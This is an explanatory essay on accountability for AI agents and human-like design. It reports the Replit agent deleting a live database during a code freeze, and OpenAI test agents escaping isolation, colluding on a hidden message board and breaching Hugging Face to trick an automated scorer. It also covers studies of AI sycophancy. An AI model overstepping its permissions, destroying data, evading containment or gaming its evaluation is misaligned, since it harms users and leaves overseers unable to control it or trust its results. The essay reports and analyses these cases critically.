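In a well-known case from July 2025, a customer reported that Replit's app-building agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the working system. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and posting about it on X. He had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025).

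Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV quotes him promising to refund Lemkin and investigate. Replit also began separating customers' development databases from those that serve live products, and improving its system for restoring earlier versions.

Replit thus treated the deletion as a fault in its design rather than in Lemkin's supervision, which is how Shneiderman thinks companies should treat many so-called human errors. Lemkin's instruction did not stop the agent. He needed an interlock, which would have blocked the deletion. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but false account of its behavior.

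### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident was much larger and arose during testing. On July 16 Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her colleagues work, disclosed an intrusion into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were running on its models.

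OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to find and exploit security weaknesses, and had deliberately reduced some safeguards. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, also took part. The agents left the isolated environment OpenAI had set up and entered other companies' systems. OpenAI also found that they had used four accounts on four other services.

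OpenAI at first thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research (2026), investigated at OpenAI's request and found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, though they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had worked out how to produce answers before the attack. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

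OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its scorer did not perform the check the agents were trying to get around. It also found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents had a very large budget for reasoning and rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. They sometimes acknowledged a problem in their recorded reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal.

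OpenAI staff had received warnings. One team noticed some of the behavior in late May, during training. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted on-call staff, who decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, the security team made repairs and testing resumed. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done only after an alert on July 19, about a week after the attack reached its height. More monitoring might have helped, but somebody also had to recognise what the early signs meant and tell the people who could stop the tests.

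OpenAI accepted responsibility, withdrew the research model from use and tightened its controls. It also said the agents were able to take "dangerous actions that no human directed". A company can be responsible for actions it did not direct, as a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite.

The agents also behaved much like the teams that researchers in human-AI teaming describe. They divided the work, shared what they knew, announced their intentions and took on common goals, but their team included no people. Good coordination among agents can make them harder for people to supervise, so it is a poor substitute for coordination with people.

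### How far the cases apply to everyday products

Neither case shows how often agents overstep. Nobody has published the number of similar Replit sessions that went well, so Lemkin's experience cannot show how often customers lost data. He was also using a mid-2025 version of the product, which Replit changed almost immediately.

The Hugging Face incident is even further from ordinary work. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software, which isn't an invoice agent's job, and had reduced their safeguards and let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. The incident shows that current models can do these things under those conditions, and that a company with a large security staff can take a week to notice, but it doesn't show how likely agents are to do them in a finance department.

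Ordinary use looks much milder in Anthropic's February data. About 80 per cent of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a reconciliation of 150 steps would still include about one irreversible action. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test results before using them.

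The published cases may also understate how often agents make less visible mistakes. People notice a missing database immediately, and a break-in at another company attracts investigators. But if an agent misapplies a supplier's discount every month, the accountant may never find out. Neither the incidents nor the usage data can show how common such mistakes are.

### Tools that exceed their instructions

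Someone who agrees with Shneiderman could argue that these cases show why agents must remain tools. Both agents had access they should not have had. Replit responded by separating the two kinds of database, a classic interlock that addressed the fault better than a more polite or communicative agent would have.

But people were already treating these agents as tools. Lemkin had given a direct order, and OpenAI had isolated its agents and assigned them tasks, but neither the order nor the isolation was enough. The gauge that blocks reverse thrust on an airliner works partly because the engine never looks for a way around it. OpenAI's agents did look for ways around their barriers, and they helped each other. The cases strongly support keeping an agent as a tool if that means limiting its access, adding a second barrier and having someone watch for attempts to get past the first. They give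 little support to the idea that calling an agent a tool, or giving it a firm instruction, will keep it within bounds.

The opposite argument is that a system able to exceed its instructions is not much like a tool, because a person must start, direct and answer for a tool. Direction failed in both the Replit and OpenAI cases. Lemkin started the agent and tried to direct it, but Replit answered for the result. OpenAI started its agents and answered for them, but by its own account nobody directed the attack.

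Still, machines have acted against their users' wishes before. The flight-control system on the 737 MAX did so with fatal results, and people still regarded it as a machine. The Replit agent can also be described as a product that failed because its maker gave it too much access. The argument that an agent is more than a tool is more convincing for the Hugging Face incident. The aircraft's system followed a fixed design and responded to a faulty sensor reading, whereas OpenAI's agents set their own intermediate goals and tried new routes when earlier ones were blocked. A user can't form much of a mental model of such a machine from its controls.

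"Teammate" isn't a better description, because Klein and colleagues required a teammate to be predictable and open to redirection, and an agent that deletes a database during a freeze meets neither requirement.

Responsibility was fairly easy to settle in these two cases because the harm was obvious and one company ran the system that caused it. It could be harder to settle in the accountant's case, since one company may have made her agent's model, another may have made the product, and her own IT department may have set the permissions. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, each could point to a log showing that she clicked "approve".

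## What human-like design does to users' trust and judgment

The accountant might click "approve" more readily if her agent seemed like a person, which critics of human-like design have long worried about. Experiments with several thousand people give only limited support to the idea that a human manner by itself increases trust, but much stronger support to a related worry about flattery.

### Features that make a system seem human

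*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a 2021 scheme that sorts the human features of chatbots into three groups: identity, such as a name or gender; wording, such as small talk and politeness; and signals, such as typing indicators and delays before a reply. The paper adds a fourth group that such schemes leave out, covering the agent's presence outside its own window. An agent may have a phone number, belong to a group chat or stay in the user's contacts. The accountant's agent similarly has an account in the company's chat.

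Each feature could affect her in a different way:

| Feature | What it might lead the accountant to do |
|---|---|
| "I" | Take "I checked the discount" as the word of somebody who can answer for it |
| A name | Think of this month's agent as the same individual who did well last month, although the model has changed |
| A voice | Rely on a confident tone instead of opening the invoice |
| Expressed feeling | Believe that an agent which says it is sorry will be more careful next time |
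| Praise | Feel surer of a decision she ought to check |
| Memory of the user | Confide in it about a colleague, because it already seems to know her |

Sharing information with an agent could be a problem even if the agent never makes a mistake. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that people may share more with an AI they consider a friend, though the information goes to a company.

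There is little evidence yet about how an assistant's memory affects users. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the users in conversations with assistants that differed in memory and social style. Style barely changed how much of a mind the simulated users attributed to the assistant. Memory led them to attribute more of one, but only when certain models played the user. People may react differently, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test next than for designing a product.

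### Whether a machine should say "I"

Shneiderman debated such features with Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, in an April 2023 online exchange called "On AI Anthropomorphism". He objected in particular to machines that say "I". That year ChatGPT had refused one of his requests by saying "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." According to Kashmir Hill's report for the New York Times, excerpted on FlowingData, he suggested it say instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. He thought this would "clarify responsibility".

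His version is better in that respect because it names the company that made the rule. The apology suggests that the program considered the request and regretted having to refuse.

Muller replied that people personify machines anyway, and that a strict division between human and machine misses useful forms of interaction. Plenty of older evidence supports his first point. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) notes that people respond to computers with the social habits they use with each other, even when they know they are dealing with software. But a tendency to personify even plain programs is hardly a reason for designers to encourage it.

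His second point is more persuasive. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* reports that people practising social and communication skills prefer highly realistic, human-like agents. If the accountant wanted to rehearse a difficult call to a supplier, a system that sounded like an irritated person would be more useful than a form. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that designers should adjust human-likeness to suit the purpose, instead of treating it only as a risk. Under this approach, the rehearsal program could say "I" and the invoice agent might not need to.

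When an agent writes emails, unlike in the refusal example, readers can mistake its "I" for a person's. If it writes "I have approved this payment" from the accountant's address, the supplier will assume that "I" means her. Removing the pronoun doesn't help much, because the supplier still can't tell from "payment approved" who approved it. The email would have to name the person who approved the payment, or explain that a program sent the message under a rule the accountant had set.

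### A chatbot called Alex

To find out what human-like design does, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else as similar as possible. The largest recent attempt is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), conducted at Google Research. Its two studies included 3,500 people in total, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI.

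In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68 per cent found it somewhat or completely human-like. When they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent its understanding of their perspective and 23 per cent its speed. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness.

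The second study randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of the chatbot. Two versions had a name (Alex in English), a human emoji, informal language and varying response times. The other two had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent delivery. In each pair, one version was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions, and the other kept to the facts.

People rated the version with all the human features modestly more human-like than the plainest one, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. They then played a game with real incentives in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, and they entrusted practically the same number to both versions. A further test indicated that any difference was smaller than what researchers conventionally call a small effect. But the human features made people write more, and the chatbot wrote more in return.

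Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the human features gave people no new reason to rely on the chatbot because they did not change how competent or intelligent it seemed.

The effects differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's stated trust, their wish to use the AI again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the name, emoji and human timing without the warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country and these comparisons were exploratory, so they are better evidence that reactions vary than of how Brazilians or Japanese people react.

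Kadambi and colleagues found a small effect of warmth on trust and a much larger effect of competence. Their 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, talked to chatbots that the researchers had instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of certain qualities. For 58 of them the qualities were warmth and competence. The figures below are the differences between the minimal and maximal versions, on seven-point scales:

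| | Seemed human-like | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.3 |

The other 57 talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when a chatbot showed it understood the user's state of mind, but didn't rise when it appeared to share the user's feelings, although it seemed more human.

These results conflict with the Google study less than they might seem to. Each participant here tried all nine combinations of two qualities, which makes differences easier to notice than when a person sees only one version. Even so, warmth affected trust far less than competence did.

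This suggests that an agent's apparent knowledge of bookkeeping is more dangerous for the accountant than a friendly name. If the agent gives a fluent but wrong explanation of a discount, she may trust it because it sounds competent. Removing the name would not help her notice the mistake.

Neither study tested work like hers, however. Talking about food has low stakes, and *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) warns that in areas such as finance, human-like features may distort how risky people think the advice is. The studies also used text and short conversations. An agent with a voice, or one she has worked beside for a year, might affect her more. Neither study varied the word "I" by itself, so Shneiderman's complaint about the pronoun remains largely untested here.

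Another difficulty in longer studies is isolating the effect of seeing a chatbot as human. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. That design can show what using the chatbot does, but researchers cannot assign people to see it as human. The users who personify it most may differ in other ways, such as being lonelier to begin with.

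### What users say they want

After the first Google study, 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer an AI that was more human-like than the one they had just used. But slides from a Stanford lecture report that, in datasets where people choose between AI answers, people overall significantly preferred the less human-like ones. Some liked a friendly, casual tone, while others found the plainer answers less wordy and more to the point, and disliked apologies from a system that has no feelings.

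The two results probably reflect different situations. People who have just chatted about food may want better company, but when people compare two answers, they usually want the better one. The accountant's situation is much closer to comparing answers.

Companies have another reason to make their products human-like. Lionel Robert, a professor at the University of Michigan, calls users' dependence a problem but adds that "it's good for business" (Hindi, 2025, *Humanlike chatbots are good for business, but risky for users*). The Google results partly fit this, since the human features led people to write more but did not increase their trust.

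### Flattery is a separate problem

Sycophancy, or flattery, is a different property from human-likeness. A warm agent called Alex can tell an accountant that her decision was a mistake, even when a program with no name flatly tells her it was reasonable.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the study Shneiderman drew attention to in March 2026, tested the two separately. The researchers first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading AI models, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

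Three experiments then compared an AI that endorsed the user's behavior with one that disapproved of it. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply from the AI. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with it over eight rounds of live chat.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
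|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with human-like or machine-like replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smaller but still clear in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. People also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of these letters, 75 per cent of those who had heard disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had heard praise.

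In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues made half the AI's replies warm, informal and human-like, and half neutral and machine-like. Style did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, nor did it significantly change the effect of flattery on either. The only effect of style that remained significant after statistical correction was on trust in the AI's integrity, which flattery raised less when the reply was human-like. The researchers conclude that changing the style is unlikely to prevent the harm from flattery.

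The study supports Shneiderman's fear that AI can make people less willing to take responsibility, but it suggests that they would be just as susceptible to flattery from an AI that sounded like a machine.

The study did not include a neutral AI for comparison, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite. The "dependence" in the title also goes beyond what the study measured. People trusted the flattering AI more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it, but the study did not track whether they did.

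A similar experiment could test mistakes at work. An agent could approve or question an accountant's decision to post an invoice without a delivery note, and researchers could then record whether she reported the problem when an auditor asked.

### Suleyman's warning about AI that seems conscious

Some opposition to human-like AI comes from people who sell it. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, published an essay called *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He expected developers to be able to build "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness, within two or three years. It would combine features such as fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, goals and claims about its own experience. He saw no evidence that current systems are conscious, but he worried that many people would believe they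 were and would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted companies to stop encouraging this belief and to design products with as few signs of consciousness as possible.

Researchers who study the possible welfare of AI systems reply that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule it out in future systems. If companies train their products to hide every sign of consciousness, they could hide the evidence that would show they were wrong to rule it out.

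Designers would also find Suleyman's advice hard to follow with agents. They can stop an invoice agent from claiming to have feelings, but it still needs to remember suppliers and pursue a goal for hours, and both abilities are on his list.

In the Google study's first questionnaire, 75 per cent of participants rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when asked directly, although the chatbot's instructions did not allow it to claim human characteristics. In the second study, the name, emoji and warmth had no significant effect on these ratings. Perhaps participants were being generous, since hardly anyone brought up consciousness unprompted. But if they meant it, removing a few human features would probably not change their minds.

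### Interfaces that look less human

Shneiderman's alternative is the control panel he proposed at CHIIR. Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, go further and question the chat window itself. They point out that products such as ChatGPT look like the apps people use to message friends, with turns, pauses and blinking dots that make computation look like thought. The reminder that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on its screen.

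They want interfaces to make the differences between people and language models as obvious as the similarities, and they propose two opposite ways of doing so:

- Anti-anthropomorphism replaces the human image with a material one. An interface might look like a fire or a generator and show how much energy the model uses. Or it might look like a data center and show what the system has inferred about the user, as an existing program called TalkTuner does.
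- Hyper-anthropomorphism exaggerates the human image until it becomes uncomfortable. One of their examples is an interface in the form of a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types. This is meant to expose both the insincerity of the praise and the surveillance involved.

So and colleagues present these as provocations and have not tested whether they reduce excessive reliance on AI. The applause would soon annoy people in an office. A display of energy use might make the accountant think about how much energy her request uses, but she couldn't use it to check whether 1,360 should have been 1,860.

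The TalkTuner idea seems more useful to her. If the screen showed that the agent took her for an expert who wanted short answers, she would know why it had stopped explaining its matches and could correct it. Another suggestion, from So and colleagues, is to use the pause before an answer to show what the model is doing. An invoice agent could use that pause to show which documents it had opened, so that she could check them.

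*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, proposes a less dramatic rule, that designers should avoid human features whose social implications go beyond what the system needs to do its job. The review suggests voices that do not perfectly reproduce human intonation, and a short introduction that explains how human-like features may affect the user. But it says interface design alone cannot remove the risks. Under this rule, the invoice agent could keep using plain language, which the accountant needs to give it instructions, but stop apologizing.

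### Laws written for companions

Lawmakers have concentrated on chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. California's SB 243 and New York's A6767 require companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human, and to have procedures for recognising suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis hotlines. An Illinois law bans chatbots designed specifically to provide therapy. Shneiderman circulated a summary of these laws from the research institute Data & Society in the same message as the sycophancy study.

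The laws mostly don't cover workplace agents. SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's operations. New York's law exempts systems that a business uses only for internal purposes or employee productivity. An agent that only reconciles invoices would therefore fall outside both laws, even if it had a human name and apologised for its mistakes.

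China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with users emotionally. That probably excludes an agent that processes invoices and has a human first name, but it might include an AI coworker that chats with an accountant about her divorce.

If the duty to disclose also covered workplace agents, it would help the supplier, who may not know that a program is writing to him, more than the accountant, who already knows. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much.

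Brookings recommends a different kind of rule, which would also apply to ordinary business software. It says laws should name the developer, company or official responsible for each choice and use the word "decide" only for people and institutions. A finance department could do the same without waiting for a law. It would record that the agent matched an invoice under a tolerance the accountant had set, and that her manager decided to let the agent post the entry.

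## What changes when an agent is called a colleague

Some companies now give an AI agent a job title and list it on the organizational chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical invoice agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, writes a short memo about anything that doesn't match, and can schedule routine invoices for payment. A manager has to sign off before any money leaves the company.

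Calling an agent a colleague might lead a manager to check its work less carefully, because she no longer thinks of the result as her own. Shneiderman's objection to the word "teammate" is similar. Wiles and colleagues tested this by giving managers identical work and changing the description of who, or what, had produced it.

### How common the practice is

They began by surveying 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, recruited through a professional network. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their company lists AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts.

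These are percentages of managers, not of companies, and people who join such a network may not be typical. The practice seems more common in large companies. Among managers who reported agents on the charts, 31 per cent worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17 per cent of those who reported none.

Some companies describe AI as both a tool and a teammate. Of the managers who had agents on their organisation charts, 51 per cent said their company presents AI as a teammate and 76 per cent said it presents AI as a tool, so some must have said both. Both figures were higher than at other companies. Employers may use the two words for different products or different audiences.

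Executives hope that treating AI as an employee will make it feel less foreign to workers, or will show investors that the company is ambitious, according to a summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues at the BCG Henderson Institute. The institute is the research arm of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI. Three of the four people who wrote the paper with the survey and experiment work at the institute, and the fourth, Wiles, is at Boston University.

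### The same documents with three descriptions

Across the whole sample, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on how well managers found errors, whether they asked for another review, or how much responsibility they took. The study's well-known effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed agents on their organizational charts.

The experiment took place in January 2026, according to its public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026). Of the managers who had answered the survey, 857 returned about a week later, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Each manager read that the documents came from one of three sources, chosen at random: an AI tool the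 manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that were correct. They also asked each manager to divide 100 points of responsibility among herself, her team, the company's leaders and the AI system.

| At companies with agents on their charts | Average with the AI tool | Estimated change with the AI employee |
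|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score, out of 100 | 44 | −7 points (16%) |
| Managers who asked for another review | 50% | +22 points (44%) |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

At the other companies, the error-detection score rose by 1.5 points, which was not significant. Those companies employed most of the managers, so in the overall average their small rise nearly cancels the subgroup's larger fall.

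These figures come from a draft dated March 13, 2026, which Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. They published another version in July with a new subtitle. It has the same 16 per cent fall and the same 23 per cent of managers with agents on their charts, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

A fall of 7 points is modest. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages. She scores about 47 if seven of her flags are correct and 40 if six are. People did poorly however the AI was described, which may be more worrying. Even when managers thought they had used a tool, they found only about 41 per cent of the errors, though they were short of time.

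### Whether managers were passing the buck

Matthew Kropp, who led BCG's side of the research, told Fortune that the extra requests for review meant people were "passing the buck" and creating work for colleagues. Wiles gave HCAMag a similar explanation, saying that if you called your spreadsheet Steve, you might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that a manager interviewed by Wiles and her colleagues already had an agent called Kevin, and that when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

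The way the experiment rewarded these requests makes them harder to interpret. Almost everyone asked for another review when asking carried no penalty, so Wiles and colleagues also offered a version with tickets at stake. A manager who asked for another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Since the typical manager had caught fewer than half, asking was usually the right choice.

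At companies with agents on their organization charts, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI employee's work were about 17 percentage points more likely to make the choice that the rules rewarded. This doesn't prove that they judged their own performance better, because when most people have done badly, anyone who asks for help more often will be right more often. But it does show that "passing the buck" is an incomplete description. A manager who reviews a budget poorly and then asks a colleague to check it protects the company better than one who reviews it poorly and signs it, though finding the errors herself would have cost less.

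"Social loafing", psychologists' term for people's tendency to make less effort when others share a task, could explain the poorer reviews. But AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) found that some participants left the effort to the AI, while most used it to extend and refine their own ideas.

### How much a subgroup result can support

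Whether the description changed these managers' reviews is one question, and whether the charts were the reason is another.

The experiment assigned the descriptions at random, so a comparison within the subgroup is fair, but the subgroup was small. If 23 per cent of those who finished the experiment had agents on their charts, they numbered about 190, or just over 60 for each description. The effect on error detection differed by about 8 points between their companies and the others, but with a conventional margin of error the true difference could be from about 1 point to 16. For the responsibility managers assigned to themselves, the corresponding range includes zero.

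To get more precise estimates, Wiles and colleagues also assumed that working at a company with agents on its charts would affect reviews of the tool's drafts and the human's drafts equally. Their graphs suggest otherwise, since managers at those companies scored better when they thought a human had written the documents. Those higher scores raise the baseline against which the AI employee is measured, so a direct comparison of the tool and the AI employee within the subgroup would probably show a fall of less than 7 points.

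Another risk is chance, since researchers who divide their data in enough ways will eventually find a group that seems to show an effect. Wiles and colleagues divided theirs by charts, daily use of AI, industry and company size. The public part of the registration lists error detection and requests for review among the planned outcomes but doesn't mention charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers chose to divide the data by charts before they saw it.

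Wiles and colleagues have a sensible explanation for the pattern. A manager who has never seen an AI employee may think ALEX-3 is just a fancy name for software, while one whose company lists agents on its org chart can take the description literally. Error detection, requests for review and responsibility all changed in the direction this explanation predicts. But all three were measured in the same few dozen people, so if those people happened to be careless reviewers, more than one measurement could be misleading.

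It is less certain that the charts themselves were the cause, because companies chose for themselves whether to put agents on them. Managers at companies that did so used AI slightly more often and were more likely to have bosses who encouraged it. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern, and none did, but some other difference might still explain it. For example, a manager who has spent a year with a good agent may have learned that its drafts rarely need much correction.

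The company-size check also showed that at companies with up to 1,000 employees, calling the AI an employee shifted about 5.5 points of responsibility to the AI system but hardly changed error detection. People may be able to assign some blame to a program without checking its work less carefully.

Finally, the descriptions differed in more than what they called the AI. In the tool version, the manager had drafted the documents herself with a program she had only recently started using. In the version with ALEX-3, the AI had drafted them on its own, had been on her team for six months, reported to her and appeared on her department's chart. People have good reason to check a new program more closely than one they have had for half a year, whatever they call it. HCAMag's statement that only one detail changed between the groups is therefore too simple. The experiment changed several details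 together, so it can't show whether the name, the reporting line or the six months mattered most.

About a quarter of the managers in the tool and human groups also misidentified the drafter when asked afterwards. If they hadn't taken in the description, it is unlikely to have affected their reviews, which may be one reason the average effects were so small.

A better test would take place inside one large company. The company could randomly assign half its teams to have an agent listed on their organization charts, tell the other teams that the same agent was software, and count the errors each group let through over several months.

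### How the result changed in the retelling

Much of the publicity omitted the limits of the findings. BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors, but doesn't mention that the March draft found such an effect only in a subgroup. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Fortune article that quotes Kropp, also gives the impression that everyone who read about an AI employee did worse. Krass explains that the differences were generally insignificant, but adds that managers were most careful with a human's work. In the full sample, their scores for the human's documents and the tool's were practically identical.

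Rogelberg also reports that participants who were assigned an AI employee worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March draft's survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate tended to have more of these worries, but this is a correlation, and companies that present AI this way may also be the ones planning to cut staff. In the experiment, reading about an AI employee had no significant effect on managers' concern for their jobs.

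Calling the agent an employee had little effect on managers' enthusiasm either. About 89 per cent of those who read about a tool already wanted to adopt AI at work, which left little room for an increase, and reading about an AI employee instead did not raise the figure. The share of managers comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee did rise, from 58 per cent to about 69 per cent. An executive who wants staff to accept an agent as a colleague might count that rise as a success, but getting staff to use AI is a different aim.

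### Sharing the blame for a bad loan

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. In the four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human.

Nyilasy and colleagues at the University of Melbourne asked about 1,800 people online to read short stories about a bank. In each story, a team of two had processed loan applications and made a serious or minor mistake. The story did not reveal which member had caused it. One member was human, and the other was an AI system for some readers and a human colleague for the rest. In some versions readers imagined themselves as the first member, and in others they read about an employee in that role. They then divided responsibility for the mistake between the two members on a scale from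 0 to 100.

| What the team had done | Whose responsibility | With an AI | With a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against applicants (study 1) | The reader's own | 48 | 41 | +7 |
| Falsified clients' finances (study 2) | An employee's | 65 | 51 | +13 |
| Put wrong file numbers on applications (study 2) | An employee's | 65 | 54 | +11 |
| Lent more than clients could repay (study 3) | The reader's own | 59 | 48 | +10 |
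| Discriminated against applicants (study 4) | The reader's own | 56 | 45 | +10 |
| Discriminated against applicants (study 4) | An employee's | 64 | 55 | +9 |

The paper's summary table gives 14 points for the falsified finances, but the averages in the text give 13. People assigned 7 to 10 points more responsibility to themselves and 9 to 14 points more to someone else.

The result is easy to overstate, because people in the first study who had worked with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility. Those who had worked with a human assigned their colleague nearly 60 per cent, so it would be just as accurate to say that people shift blame to a colleague more readily than to a machine. Opinions also varied more when the partner was an AI. People in that group accepted more blame on average, but some blamed the AI heavily.

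Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because an AI seems less autonomous. People believe it works within limits set by others, whereas a human could have questioned or refused to go along with the decision. In the second study, readers rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and these ratings accounted statistically for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. The researchers found no support for two other explanations: that people took the blame because AI threatened their sense of worth, or that it mattered how much of a mind they thought the AI had.

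The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Readers assigned responsibility before they rated autonomy, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the answer they had just given. The researchers did not vary how much autonomy the AI had. They did not preregister the studies either, though they have made the data public. But the difference appeared in all four studies, which makes it more reliable than a result from one subgroup, at least for stories like these.

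### Why both results can hold

The two groups of researchers could both be right, because they made different comparisons. Wiles and colleagues emphasise the difference between an AI employee and an AI tool, while the Melbourne studies compared an AI partner with a human one and did not include a tool. An accountant, for example, could feel most responsible for an invoice she had matched with a program, somewhat less for one that an AI colleague had matched, and least for one that her human assistant had matched.

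The averages from the managers' experiment fit this order. Managers assigned themselves about 59 per cent of the responsibility with the tool, 58 with the AI employee and 56 with the human employee, but these differences are too small to rule out chance.

The order did not hold everywhere. At companies without agents on their charts, managers took an estimated 4 points more responsibility when ALEX-3 had drafted the documents than when the human Alex had. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but this one was not significant. At companies with agents on their charts, managers took about 6 points less responsibility with ALEX-3 than with Alex. Perhaps people stop thinking of an AI as a limited machine once their employer has given it an official position. That would reconcile the results, but the evidence for it comes from the same small subgroup, and the idea needs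 its own test.

The situations also differed. The managers supervised ALEX-3 and had to approve its drafts, whereas readers of the bank stories imagined an equal partner. The readers also knew that an audit had blamed the team for something that had gone wrong, while the managers divided responsibility for documents that had not yet harmed anyone. The managers could assign some of that responsibility to their leaders or the rest of the team, but the readers had only two choices.

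The managers reviewed actual documents, which is the most important difference for supervision. Nobody in the Melbourne studies had a chance to catch the bad loan, so those studies can't show whether people who accept more responsibility also check more carefully. An accountant might approve a double payment without opening the invoice and still sincerely say it was her fault. A company that wants to prevent double payments should rely more on the managers' experiment, despite its weaknesses, than on the Melbourne participants' responses to a story.

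### Job titles and permissions

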